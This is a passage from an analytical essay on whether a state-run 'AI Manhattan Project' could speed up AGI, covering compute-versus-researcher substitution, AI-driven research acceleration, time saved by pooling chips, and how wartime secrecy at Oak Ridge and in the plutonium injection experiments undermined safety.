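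A state can order chips faster than it can train researchers, so it matters whether one can replace the other. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They used 27 observations from between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year.

They start from the growth equation, but split research effort R into research compute K and labour L:

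R = [γ · K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) · L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

γ (gamma) is the weight on compute. σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, which says how easily one input can take the place of the other. If σ is above 1, researchers with more compute can get by with fewer colleagues. If it is close to 0, the two are like bicycle frames and wheels, and more of one is useless without more of the other.

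Nobody can observe σ directly, so Whitfill and Wu inferred it from what companies bought as prices changed. If a company keeps its costs as low as possible, then:

ln(K ÷ L) = constant + σ · ln(wage ÷ price of compute)

Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers during these years, and companies used far more of it per employee. The equation gives a σ of 2.58, meaning that when researchers became 1 per cent more expensive relative to compute, companies used about 2.6 per cent more compute per employee. This suggests that compute can replace researchers quite well.

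But researchers may need to test their ideas on models nearly as large as the best ones, and those models keep growing. So Whitfill and Wu tried a version in which the useful input is the number of near-frontier experiments a company can afford, calculated as research compute divided by training compute. Such experiments became more expensive even as chips became cheaper. This version gives a σ of −0.10. Their theory doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that experiments and people can't replace each other at all.

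The table shows how much these results would matter to a programme. It assumes that compute and staff start with equal weight and that the largest models stay the same size.

| What the programme multiplies by ten | Research effort if σ = 2.58 | Research effort if σ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Research compute only | 4.6 times as much | No change |
| Researchers only | 4.6 times as much | No change |
| Both | 10 times as much | 10 times as much |

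With λ at 0.5, even the 4.6-fold increase would make progress only about 2.1 times faster. In the version based on experiments, extra chips would not speed up the search for better algorithms if the government enlarged its training runs to match. With ten times the chips and training runs ten times larger, each experiment would need ten times as much computing power, so researchers could run no more of them than before. The larger runs would still produce better models.

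It is hard to choose between the two results. The version based on compute uses better data, but if it were right, adjusting for the size of the largest models should not have changed σ, and it changed σ enormously. The version based on experiments has a more basic problem. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute in most years, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. That assumption fixes the number of experiments in advance, and this was the quantity they wanted to study.

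Epoch AI's figures suggest that OpenAI's research compute in 2024 was about nine times what its final runs used. Using a ratio of nine instead of a third in every year wouldn't change σ, but a ratio that rose or fell over time could change it a lot. Until companies publish figures for this ratio, a sensible planner would both buy chips and hire people. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a better test, in which companies give research teams random amounts of staff and compute and compare the results. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster their work would go with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

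### Buying AI researchers

Groves couldn't have hired another von Neumann for the Manhattan Project, and a sudden rise in spending tends to bid up scientists' pay. AI systems could change this, because anyone with a good enough model and enough chips can run thousands of copies of it at once. The supply of chips, rather than of researchers, would then limit research.

AI companies are already using AI in their own work. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. At Codex, OpenAI's coding product, the share of working days on which contributors added code that would have taken very high effort rose from about 2 to about 8 per cent in a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Anthropic's staff estimated that its Claude Mythos Preview model made them about four times as productive. In a wider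 survey by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, technical workers estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. People are poor judges of their own productivity, though, and Cunningham and colleagues think Anthropic's figure is very likely too high.

If AI makes AI research faster, better models should help to produce still better ones. Cunningham and colleagues asked how strong this loop would have to be to keep accelerating without any more people or chips. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Claude Opus 4.8, for instance, scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. Their calculation has three steps:

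1. Research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, so 1 per cent more effort has bought about 1 per cent more efficiency.
2. Past models suggest that a one-point gain takes about 15 per cent more efficiency.
3. Each one-point gain must therefore raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent to pay for the next one.

The best available evidence suggests the actual figure is about 9 per cent per point. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between February 2025, when it launched its coding agent, and the release of Claude Opus 4.8. The estimate assumes that staff became four times as productive over that period. By this measure the acceleration isn't yet self-sustaining, although Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point is growing.

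The threshold depends heavily on the disputed rate of algorithmic progress. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, and effort still triples, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent and the loop would already be strong enough. With the 2.1-fold rate from Gundlach and colleagues, it rises to about 23 per cent. Research effort has also probably grown faster since AI agents began contributing, which would raise the threshold. The 9 per cent figure is just as uncertain. If staff are only twice as productive, it falls to about 4 per cent, below the lowest of these thresholds.

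In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) ran 200,000 simulations with a different model, and 49 per cent of them produced a self-sustaining acceleration. The share was zero in the fifth of simulations where efficiency grew slowest and 85 per cent in the fifth where it grew fastest. Tadepalli warns against reading 49 per cent as a probability. The model leaves out the compute needed for experiments, which could be one of the biggest obstacles.

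A crash programme could benefit from the loop even if the loop never becomes self-sustaining. At 9 per cent per point, with a threshold of 15, each extra unit of research effort that the government paid for would eventually have the effect of about 2.4 units, because better models would add further effort. The true multiplier is probably smaller, since the 9 per cent relies on Anthropic's generous estimate.

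This kind of labour can do only so much research. METR had AI agents compete with people at speeding up the training of a small language model. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1 per cent of improvement. The agents found the first improvements more cheaply, but after a few thousand dollars per attempt they mostly stopped finding new ones. AI researchers also run on the same kinds of chips as experiments. If σ is close to zero, a government that filled its data centres with AI researchers would leave them with no compute to test their ideas. A government without a leading model of its own would also have to get its AI researchers from the companies it wanted to outpace.

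### The case that key ideas are missing

Some well-informed people think that no amount of chips, staff or AI agents would be enough with today's methods. Patel (2026), in *The sample efficiency black hole*, bases this argument on sample efficiency, which is how much data a learner needs to work competently in a new field. People need very little, while Patel sees AI's many abilities as depending on an enormous amount. Patel isn't convinced that AI models have become much more sample-efficient in recent years, and thinks companies have mostly widened and improved the data instead.

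Companies' spending supports the argument, as Patel pointed out in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. They pay suppliers to build practice environments where an AI learns skills such as using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. A new employee doesn't need a simulation of every program in the office. If companies were close to an AI that learned as people do, they would have little reason to teach it these skills one at a time.

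Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs a rival company, has a similar view. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and expects another age of research from 2026. Gundlach and colleagues' findings fit this account. If two changes produced most of the measured gain, the next large gain may also have to wait for a new design, and nobody can predict when one will come.

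So far, though, the lack of such an idea hasn't stopped progress. METR measures how long a skilled person would need to do the software and research tasks that AI can complete in half of attempts. Tadepalli notes that this length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. AI is also getting better at the judgement that research requires. Anthropic compared its models with human researchers at deciding what to do next in an AI research project. Models released in 2025 made the better decision half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time in April 2026.

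These results don't fully answer Patel, because software and AI research are the fields where companies have the most data and can most easily check the answers. Cunningham and colleagues take seriously the possibility of a narrow acceleration, in which AI gets better quickly at coding, mathematics and improving algorithms but much more slowly at messier work. They think AI agents might keep raising benchmark scores without finding a way for models to learn efficiently in unfamiliar settings, or might find one in the process.

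The weakest step in the missing-ideas argument is the inference that AGI needs a new idea because AI learns less efficiently than people. A model that has practised nearly every kind of office work could do that work, however inefficiently it learned. This depends on whether companies can produce enough data. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the objection that AI would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which could take decades to collect, and concludes that data shortages would slow an acceleration but not stop it. AI agents might help by testing which training data works best.

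### How far AI is short of ideas

For the next few generations of models, compute and data look like tighter limits than ideas, particularly in fields where a computer can check the answer. Ideas do not limit AI research in the way they limited cancer research in 1971, because AI researchers have a method that improves as they spend more on it and a long list of experiments they would run if they had the chips.

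It is less clear whether this path leads all the way to AGI. Like the bomb physicists of 1942, AI researchers can name remaining problems, such as learning from little data. But they don't agree on whether AGI requires solving that one, and no proposed solution has general support. The field may be on Levin and Maas's runway with one important idea still missing, much as the Manhattan Project was before anyone knew how to make implosion work.

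Extra money would also let researchers test candidates for a missing idea on models large enough to show whether they work. If the idea turned up early, a large programme could exploit it quickly. If it didn't, the government would own many chips and some very capable software but would still lack the idea.

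## How much time a state programme could save

A government that controlled enough chips could do a very large training run earlier than any company would. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) estimates that a US government project could bring computing power forward by about two years if it took over private companies' AI computing power and spent about the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or Apollo did at its peak.

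### The estimate from July 2025

Berg and Ho based their budget on NASA's at the height of Apollo, which was about 0.8 per cent of American GDP, equivalent to $244 billion a year in 2025. (The Congressional Research Service's figure of 0.4 per cent covers only Apollo.) They assumed three years of spending, with 80 per cent going on hardware.

They then converted dollars into computation. AI developers measure a training run by its total number of arithmetic operations, such as additions and multiplications. For each dollar of its price, Nvidia's H100 chip could do about 22 billion operations a second. Berg and Ho assumed that a dollar would buy 30 per cent more each year, that the run would last 100 days (8.64 million seconds), and that the chips would do 40 per cent of the work they could do in theory. They doubled the result because chips work twice as fast with less precise numbers:

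0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × 244 billion × 22 billion × 8.64 million × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations

As a check, they extrapolated Nvidia's sales and found that the United States would have chips equal to about 27 million H100s by the end of 2027. Running them all for 100 days would give about 3 × 10²⁹ operations. They settled on 2 × 10²⁹, about 500 times as many as xAI had used to train Grok 3, the largest training run known at the time.

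They calculated that the 27 million chips would need 7.4 gigawatts of power, more than New York City uses on average. They thought a government could secure that much, because power companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027 and officials could use the Defense Production Act to get equipment ahead of other buyers. The power plants would cost only about $8 billion, so the project could easily pay extra to build them faster.

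The budget adds little to what companies were going to spend anyway. Berg and Ho's extrapolation put private hardware spending at about $230 billion a year, almost the same as the Apollo-sized budget. If the largest private run had grown fourfold a year from Grok 3, it would have reached about 2 × 10²⁸ operations by the end of 2027, a tenth the size of the state's run. Berg and Ho attribute a factor of 4 to 5 of this tenfold gap to pooling the companies' machines. The remaining factor of about two comes from using more of the machines for a single run, which a company with customers to serve would be reluctant to do.

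### What pooling is worth

To turn extra computing power into time, we can ask how long the leading company would take to reach the same level by itself:

months saved = 12 × ln(multiple of compute) ÷ ln(yearly growth)

If compute grows fourfold a year, a state programme with 4 to 5 times the compute would save 12 to 14 months, which agrees with Berg and Ho's estimate of about a year.

Newer figures make the multiple a little smaller. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1.00 million and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) 0.62 million. Together they were using 6.1 million, 3.5 times as many as OpenAI alone. The estimate for DeepMind is very uncertain. If its figure were at the top of the range, about 2.5 million, DeepMind would be the leader and the pool would be only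 2.8 times what DeepMind was using alone.

A government could get a larger multiple by taking chips from other uses. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 was used to serve customers. If the state stopped all five companies from serving customers, its project would have about seven times OpenAI's research compute. It could go further and take every AI chip in the country. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's working stock at the end of 2025 at roughly 16 million H100 equivalents, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of the computing power added since 2022 went to the United States. Taking all the chips in the country would give the project about 13 times OpenAI's research compute, but would also shut down scientific models, advertising systems and much else.

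| What the state pools | Multiple | Growth of 2.6-fold a year | Growth of 4-fold a year | Growth of 5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five companies, still serving customers | 3.5 | 16 months | 11 months | 9 months |
| Berg and Ho's range (midpoint) | 4.5 | 19 months | 13 months | 11 months |
| Five companies, no customers | 7 | 24 months | 17 months | 15 months |
| Every AI chip in the country | 13 | 32 months | 22 months | 19 months |

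The growth rates come from different measures. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. OpenAI's own compute grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025, and the compute used in the largest training runs grows fivefold a year. Pooling saves more time when growth is slow, because the leading company would take longer to match the pooled compute on its own.

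Companies have begun to pool some of their computing power themselves. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 data centre, and the price could reach $15 billion a year with part of a second site included. The state has less to gain from merging companies when the strongest already rent machines from the weaker ones.

### The figures for 2026

Private spending has grown so much that an Apollo-sized budget no longer looks large. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expected to spend $720 billion to $740 billion on capital projects in 2026. They spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. An Apollo-sized programme would add $244 billion a year, or about a third. If that bought a third more chips for everyone, and computing power were growing fourfold a year, developers would reach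 a given level of computing power about ten weeks sooner.

Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts American investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking at 1.4 per cent of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, double its earlier share. That exceeds NASA's 0.8 per cent and is more than three times Apollo's share. Slok's *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that forecasters expect the largest cloud companies to invest about 3 per cent of GDP a year from 2027 to 2029.

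But most of this money doesn't pay for research on more capable models. The five leading AI companies used less than 40 per cent of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025, and if the others divide their chips as OpenAI does, about half of those were serving customers. On that basis, frontier research takes up roughly a fifth of the investment, or about 0.3 per cent of GDP. So although the private build-out as a whole has passed Apollo's share of GDP, the research part may still be slightly below it. A state could close that gap more quickly by redirecting existing chips to research than by buying new ones.

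The chips have arrived faster than Berg and Ho expected. Manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s worldwide by the end of 2025, and the stock was roughly tripling each year. If 72 per cent of them went to the United States, the country probably passed 27 million in the second half of 2026, more than a year earlier than Berg and Ho expected. Bogaart and colleagues report that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

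Power is a bigger obstacle than the 2025 estimate suggested. In November 2026 the largest AI data centre, which Amazon runs for Anthropic in Indiana, had about 1.04 gigawatts of capacity for its computers, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The largest one under construction, a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, should reach 2.26 gigawatts in 2028, still far below 7.4 gigawatts.

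Even 7.4 gigawatts looks too low for 27 million chips. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 has the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s and a capacity of 946 megawatts, or 860 watts per H100 equivalent. Berg and Ho's figures work out at 274 watts. They appear to have assumed that a chip doing 40 per cent of its maximum work draws 40 per cent of its maximum power, but real chips draw much more. At Colossus 2's rate the project would need 23 gigawatts. Meta's Hyperion site, due in 2028, should need only about 450 watts per H100 equivalent, which would bring the total to 12 gigawatts. No government could supply that much power in one place by the end of 2027. It would have to spread the run over many existing sites, where the chips already have power but exchange data more slowly between sites.

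The largest training runs have grown much less than the supply of chips. According to Epoch AI, the largest publicly known run is still Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic has disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than 10²⁶, although the biggest may have used more. Colossus 2 alone could do about 7.5 × 10²⁷ operations in 100 days, 15 times as many as Grok 4 needed. Companies already have the machines for a much bigger run and, unless they are keeping such runs secret, have found better uses for them.

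### What a state could still add

Officials could speed up permits, though companies already build quickly. Large AI data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years, and xAI built the first part of Colossus in just over four months. Faster permits would help only sites that aren't yet under way, so a programme that started now would bring little benefit before 2028.

Power is a better use of public authority because it costs far less than the computers. Berg and Ho put the cost of gas-fired capacity at about $1 billion per gigawatt, while Epoch AI estimates the capital cost of the 1.1-gigawatt Indiana site at $35 billion. A government could pay three times the normal price for turbines and add less than a tenth to the cost of a site. But turbine factories have queues too, so part of the extra payment would only push other customers back.

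A priority order for chips would likewise help the leading project if the chips came from advertising systems, but would do much less good if they came from another frontier laboratory. The price of renting AI chips rose about 30 per cent in 2026. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Microsoft lowered its spending forecast by $5 billion because suppliers were late in delivering capacity, and that its finance chief, Amy Hood, said demand still exceeded supply.

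Pooling therefore remains the largest contribution a state could make. Pooling hardware would also be fairly easy to organise, because five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI.

### A fixed gain in time

Pooling companies' compute gives a project a head start that doesn't grow, because a government can merge the same companies only once. Suppose the leading company's compute would grow fourfold a year, and a merger multiplies it by 3.5 on the first day. If the merged project's compute also grows fourfold a year, the project stays about 11 months ahead of where the company would have been.

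To make growth permanently faster, the state would have to keep increasing its contribution relative to private spending. If it spends a third as much as the private sector every year, for example, it gains about ten weeks once and then has to keep paying to hold on to them. The feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research is a possible exception.

The head start could also shrink if a state project stopped selling its models. Sales pay for much of the companies' growth, and Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Taxpayers would have to replace the lost income just to keep buying chips at the same rate.

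But private growth can't continue at its present rate indefinitely. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading companies have absorbed most of the world's chips, they could keep growing fourfold a year only if the industry more than doubled its investment annually, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Amazon spent $42.4 billion more than it took in over the past year. Investors are already uneasy, and Alphabet's shares fell almost 13 per cent in a day after its October results. State money would make a much bigger difference if private money ran out.

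### Earlier compute and earlier AGI

Berg and Ho estimated when a training run of a certain size could happen, but such a run might not produce AGI. OpenAI's experience with GPT-4.5, a very large model it released in February 2025, suggests that scale alone may not be enough. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI analyst Josh You believes that OpenAI found the model worse at coding than a smaller one from Anthropic. OpenAI then used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, because it got better returns from post-training. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI couldn't have expanded post-training to the same scale in time.

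Even if a larger run always gives a better model, progress comes from better algorithms as well as more chips. Researchers often multiply the two to get "effective compute". If chips and algorithms each make training three times as powerful every year, effective compute grows ninefold a year. Pooling 3.5 times the chips would then equal about 14 months of growth in chips, but only about seven months of progress towards a fixed level of capability.

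That figure depends on the disputed rate at which algorithms improve. Pooling saves a little over four months at Ho's best guess of tenfold a year, and almost ten months at the Dwarkesh Podcast's 1.57-fold. If AGI needs an idea nobody has had, the larger run alone saves no time.

### What would slow the programme down

Engineers can't jump straight to a run 500 times larger than the last one. Berg and Ho note that companies first do smaller runs to find out what goes wrong, and that GPT-4.5 took OpenAI more time and effort than it had expected, perhaps partly for this reason. If a project scaled up in tenfold steps and each run lasted 100 days, it would need three runs to get from Grok 3's size to 2 × 10²⁹ operations. That would take 300 days, not counting time to fix problems between runs. Training for longer to make up for having fewer chips doesn't help much. Runs have been getting about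 1.4 times as long each year, and beyond nine months it is usually better to wait and start with newer chips and methods. Epoch AI expects companies to reach that limit around 2027.

The effect of bureaucracy is harder to measure. Davidson and Hadshar, who analysed whether the West should merge its AGI projects, expect a single project to be more bureaucratic and less innovative, but they don't estimate by how much. A reader commented under their essay that research speed depends on thousands of small decisions about hiring, debugging and which ideas to pursue, so a badly run organisation with ten times the budget could make less progress than a well-run one. One of the two authors tentatively agreed that merging was more likely to slow AI development than to speed it up, but hadn't worked out how much more compute a merged project would have. With 3.5 times the compute, the merged project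 could lose a fair amount of efficiency and still progress faster, but not if its researchers became half as productive for several years.

The Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025) reports that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy brought together six professional forecasters and five policy experts. They too were sceptical that the government could manage AI development directly, because the talent is specialised and dispersed and private companies are firmly in the lead. This is an informed judgement about feasibility and includes no estimate of the delay.

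Security clearances could exclude many of the best people. The US government normally gives clearances only to citizens, and a top-secret clearance has recently taken around eight months. MacroPolo, a think tank, found that 38 per cent of leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had taken their first degrees in China, and 37 per cent in the United States. Some of the foreign-born researchers have since become citizens, but officials might still hesitate to clear people with family in China. A government in a hurry can bend these rules. Enrico Fermi wasn't yet an American citizen when his team achieved the first nuclear chain reaction, and Groves personally ordered a clearance for Oppenheimer over the objections of security officers.

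Other researchers might refuse to join. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and about a dozen resigned. Google then decided not to renew the contract. But Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left the Manhattan Project on moral grounds, after learning in late 1944 that Germany had no serious bomb programme. Much would therefore depend on whether researchers believed the emergency was real. Pay matters too, because a government salary couldn't compete with the enormous sums Meta has offered top researchers to move.

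A merger would also remove the competition that shows managers when they are wrong. OpenAI could see that its large GPT-4.5 run had been a poor way to improve coding because a rival's smaller model did better at it. In a single project, the team with the smaller model might never have got the chips to try. A merged project could keep some competition by funding rival teams, as Groves did with uranium, but it would then lose some of the benefit of pooling.

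### Nine worked cases

The cases below combine these effects for a subsidy to companies, a pooling of their computing power, and full state control. They show how the assumptions interact and aren't forecasts. All of them assume the following:

- Without a programme, companies build AGI in five years, at the end of 2031.
- AGI needs a fixed amount of effective compute and no missing idea.
- Chips and algorithms each make training three times as powerful every year, so companies need ten triplings in total, five from each.
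- The extra chips are in place before the final run.

The time to AGI is then:

years = (10 − triplings from extra chips + years of research lost) ÷ (2 + change in research speed)

For example, 3.5 times the chips equals 1.14 triplings. "Research lost" is time when algorithms don't improve because teams are merging, staff are moving and people are waiting for clearances. Each lost year means one less tripling. If research runs 10 per cent slower after that, algorithms improve by 0.9 triplings a year instead of one.

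| Design and case | Chips | Research lost | Research speed | AGI arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidy, low | No change | None | No change | No sooner |
| Subsidy, middle | 1.17 times | None | No change | 1 month sooner |
| Subsidy, high | 2 times | None | No change | 4 months sooner |
| Pooling, low | 2 times | 1 year | 15% slower | 7 months later |
| Pooling, middle | 3.5 times | 6 months | No change | 4 months sooner |
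| Pooling, high | 7 times | 3 months | 25% faster | 15 months sooner |
| State control, low | 2 times | 18 months | 30% slower | 17 months later |
| State control, middle | 4.7 times | 1 year | 10% slower | About the same time |
| State control, high | 13 times | 6 months | 25% faster | 16 months sooner |

In the low case for subsidies, public money only replaces private money or raises prices. In the middle case, the government adds a third to private spending, but higher prices absorb half of that. In the high case, it uses priority orders to double the leading companies' chips. For pooling, the leader already has half of the pool in the low case, the middle case uses the five companies' figures for 2025, and in the high case those companies stop serving customers. For state control, the state adds a third more chips to the pool in the middle case and takes every AI chip in the country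 in the high case.

The figures for chips are based on data, but those for lost research and research speed are guesses, because nobody has merged several frontier AI companies. The high cases assume that researchers gain a lot from sharing secrets and no longer repeating one another's work. The middle pooling case assumes that this gain and the slowdown from bureaucracy cancel out.

The subsidy saves the least time, but it is the only design with no risk of delay. For the two merged designs, the difference between good and bad management is about two years or more, far more than any plausible change in the budget would make. Full state control does slightly worse than pooling in the middle case because its extra chips don't make up for the extra disruption.

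The results also depend on how close AGI is. If companies were only two years from AGI, the middle pooling case would still save about four months, but new data centres would come too late to help, and a year of disruption would use up half the remaining time. If AI systems were already doing most of the research, getting better models a few months earlier could save more time than the formula allows for.

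All nine cases assume that private investment keeps growing. If investors pulled back and computing power grew by only 50% a year, while algorithms improved as before, companies would need about 7.3 years to build AGI. A government that kept computing power growing at the old rate would save more than two years, but it would have to spend at least $1 trillion a year, over four times the Apollo-sized budget, and increase that sum every year.

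## What secrecy did to safety

Governments have usually kept their most ambitious weapons programmes secret, and they might well do the same with AGI. Secrecy affects safety because preventing an accident requires someone to notice a hazard, understand what it could do, and report it to a person who has the authority to act and does so. A worker who sees a leak but doesn't know the liquid is poisonous may never mention it. A manager who hears about the leak may not fix it if nobody outside the plant will find out.

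Compartmentalisation, which means giving each worker only the information needed for their own task, makes it harder for people inside a programme to understand and report hazards. Secrecy towards the public mostly weakens the pressure to act, because journalists, courts and legislators who have never heard of a hazard can't force managers to deal with it.

### Working without knowing why

General Groves imposed compartmentalisation across the Manhattan Project. At Y-12, the magnetic separation plant at Oak Ridge, a young chemist, Bill Wilcox, had to call the uranium he worked with "Tuballoy", under threat of imprisonment, according to the Nuclear Museum's *William J. Wilcox, Jr.'s Interview (2006)*. In another interview on the museum's site, W. K. MacCready recalls that managers at Hanford's plutonium separation plant could not identify any of the chemicals to the operators who used them.

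Los Alamos bought its equipment through offices in Los Angeles, New York and Chicago, whose staff knew nothing about the laboratory's work. A buyer in New York might accept a plastic part in place of a metal one, unaware that the physicist cared only about the chemical composition. Inside the laboratory, Oppenheimer's policy was to give staff any information that would help them work more effectively, but this didn't always happen.

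In *Los Alamos From Below*, Richard Feynman, one of the laboratory's physicists, recalled a group of young soldiers who ran IBM calculating machines without knowing what the numbers meant. Oppenheimer got special permission for Feynman to tell them that they were helping to design a bomb. They had solved three problems in the previous nine months, and they solved nine in the next three months. They also began inventing better methods and working at night without supervision. Feynman credited only the explanation, but he had also just replaced a supervisor who had stopped supervising, and the group had learned to run several problems at once.

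### Storing uranium at Oak Ridge

Oak Ridge's staff kept getting their measurements of uranium-235 wrong, so the physicist Emilio Segrè asked to go there to see what they were doing. The army at first refused, because it wanted to keep information about the bomb at Los Alamos. When Segrè got in, he saw workers wheeling a large bottle of uranium dissolved in water. He asked whether they would handle purified uranium the same way, and they saw no reason not to.

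Army officers had worked out that the plant would never hold enough purified uranium for a bomb, and concluded that it was safe. They didn't know that water slows neutrons down and that slow neutrons are much better at splitting uranium-235. A bare sphere of the pure metal has to weigh about 50 kilograms to sustain a chain reaction, but less than one kilogram is enough when dissolved in water. None of the workers who could see the plant's bottles and boxes knew they were dangerous, and the physicists who would have known couldn't see the storerooms.

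Oppenheimer had two groups calculate how much uranium could safely be kept together, and sent Feynman to Oak Ridge with the results. Feynman found boxes stacked on both sides of a wall that could not stop neutrons. This was easy to fix by spacing the boxes further apart and adding cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, to the uranium solutions. But the colonel in charge wanted Feynman to give the staff rules without explaining the physics. Feynman answered that people couldn't obey rules they didn't understand, and that Los Alamos would not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff were told the physics. The colonel agreed after thinking for five minutes. The plant's engineers then learned to do the calculations themselves and redesigned the new plant so that no single stuck valve could cause an accident.

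Feynman told this story about 30 years later, and he enjoyed telling stories. In *Comments on the "Weinberg" Issue* (1985), the physicist Dixon Callihan was confident that the designers of K-25, Oak Ridge's gaseous diffusion plant, had recognised the danger early and guarded against it as far as they knew how. The official Manhattan District history of K-25 reports that the plant's managers saw the importance of accurate uranium accounts as early as January 1945. But Feynman doesn't name the plant, and the chemicals he mentions fit Y-12 better than K-25. Even if K-25's designers knew about the danger, the people moving the bottles may not have.

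Feynman exaggerated the likely result when he said the plant "would have blown up", because a chain reaction in a solution usually gives off a burst of deadly radiation without much of an explosion. Y-12 had such an accident on June 16, 1958, when enriched uranium solution ran into a container of an unsafe shape. The accident exposed eight employees to radiation, but most of the building was back in use within four hours, according to *Special Nuclear Materials*, a government progress report.

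### Safer work inside a secret programme

By 1946 the people running K-25 were handling the problem much better, although the work was still secret. They wanted to enrich uranium to about 95 per cent, which made an accidental chain reaction easier to start. Groves's district engineer asked three people for a safety review: the director of Los Alamos, a vice-president of the company that ran the plant, and the former president of the company that had designed it. The Manhattan District history records that they consulted Edward Teller, who saw a "considerable chance" of an accidental chain reaction over time and thought the plant needed local staff who worried about the problem continually.

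The reviewers approved the plan on condition that the plant employed physicists who understood critical masses, kept closer track of its uranium and checked its equipment for dangerous build-ups. One reviewer wanted to stop production if the amount of uranium missing, plus the uncertainty in the accounts, exceeded a critical mass. Another objected that the uncertainty alone would always pass that limit eventually, and trusted physical inspections more. Groves gave his final approval in December and told his staff to make sure the plant took the precautions. Two of the three reviewers had an interest in the plant, so the review was hardly independent, but people who understood the hazard could now report it to someone with the power to act.

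Understanding a hazard doesn't guarantee safety, though. Two Los Alamos scientists died after setting off chain reactions by hand in 1945 and 1946. The second was Louis Slotin, who, according to Callihan, had recently guided K-25's own experiments on critical masses. When a colleague asked him to demonstrate an assembly, Slotin offered to do it "in about two minutes". *Lessons Learned From Early Criticality Accidents* (Malenfant, 1996) reproduces the account of a witness who joked that he would leave if Slotin did it that fast but, like everyone else, trusted Slotin's judgement. Malenfant blames the accident on the lack of any plan, the cluttered room and a disregard for the hazard that came from familiarity.

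A 1967 safety analysis by Oak Ridge National Laboratory required staff to suspend an experiment if anyone taking part doubted that it was safe, and to resolve the doubt before continuing. After Slotin's accident, Los Alamos stopped assembling critical masses by hand and resumed the work only when it had a building where staff could do it by remote control.

### The radiation experiments

Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working for the US government injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium to see how quickly the body got rid of it, so that they could set safe limits for plutonium workers. Hardly any of the patients knew what they were getting. The existence of plutonium was a military secret during the war, but Smyth's official account made it public in August 1945.

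The civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) took over the nuclear programme in January 1947 and chose to keep the injections secret. In a memo that year, the AEC ordered officials to classify documents about human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits", according to Deseret News' *Fear of suits bad publicity fueled secrecy* (1994).

The memo became public through the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, which President Clinton set up in 1994. Its 1995 report identified almost 4,000 experiments the government sponsored between 1944 and 1974, most of which used small amounts of radioactive material and probably did no physical harm. In *The AEC's Reaction*, a chapter available from the Department of Energy, the committee concluded that the AEC hid the plutonium injections evidently to avoid bad publicity and legal liability, and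 not for reasons directly related to national security.

AEC officials had therefore understood the problem, and they issued new requirements for future research on people. But they didn't tell the patients, who could have sued or asked their own doctors to watch for illness. In 1973, researchers examined some of the survivors again, still without telling them about the plutonium.

The same motive affected workplace safety. The committee quoted an Oak Ridge official who opposed releasing papers about hazards to employees, who most needed the information, because each release led to more insurance claims and made labour relations harder.

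A congressional subcommittee described the injections in 1986, but most Americans heard about them only in 1993, when the reporter Eileen Welsome identified several of the patients in the *Albuquerque Tribune*. The advisory committee recommended compensation where the government had tried to avoid liability or embarrassment by concealing its part in an experiment. Clinton responded by ordering federal agencies to review their rules for research on people, according to the American Institute of Physics.

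### Mayak

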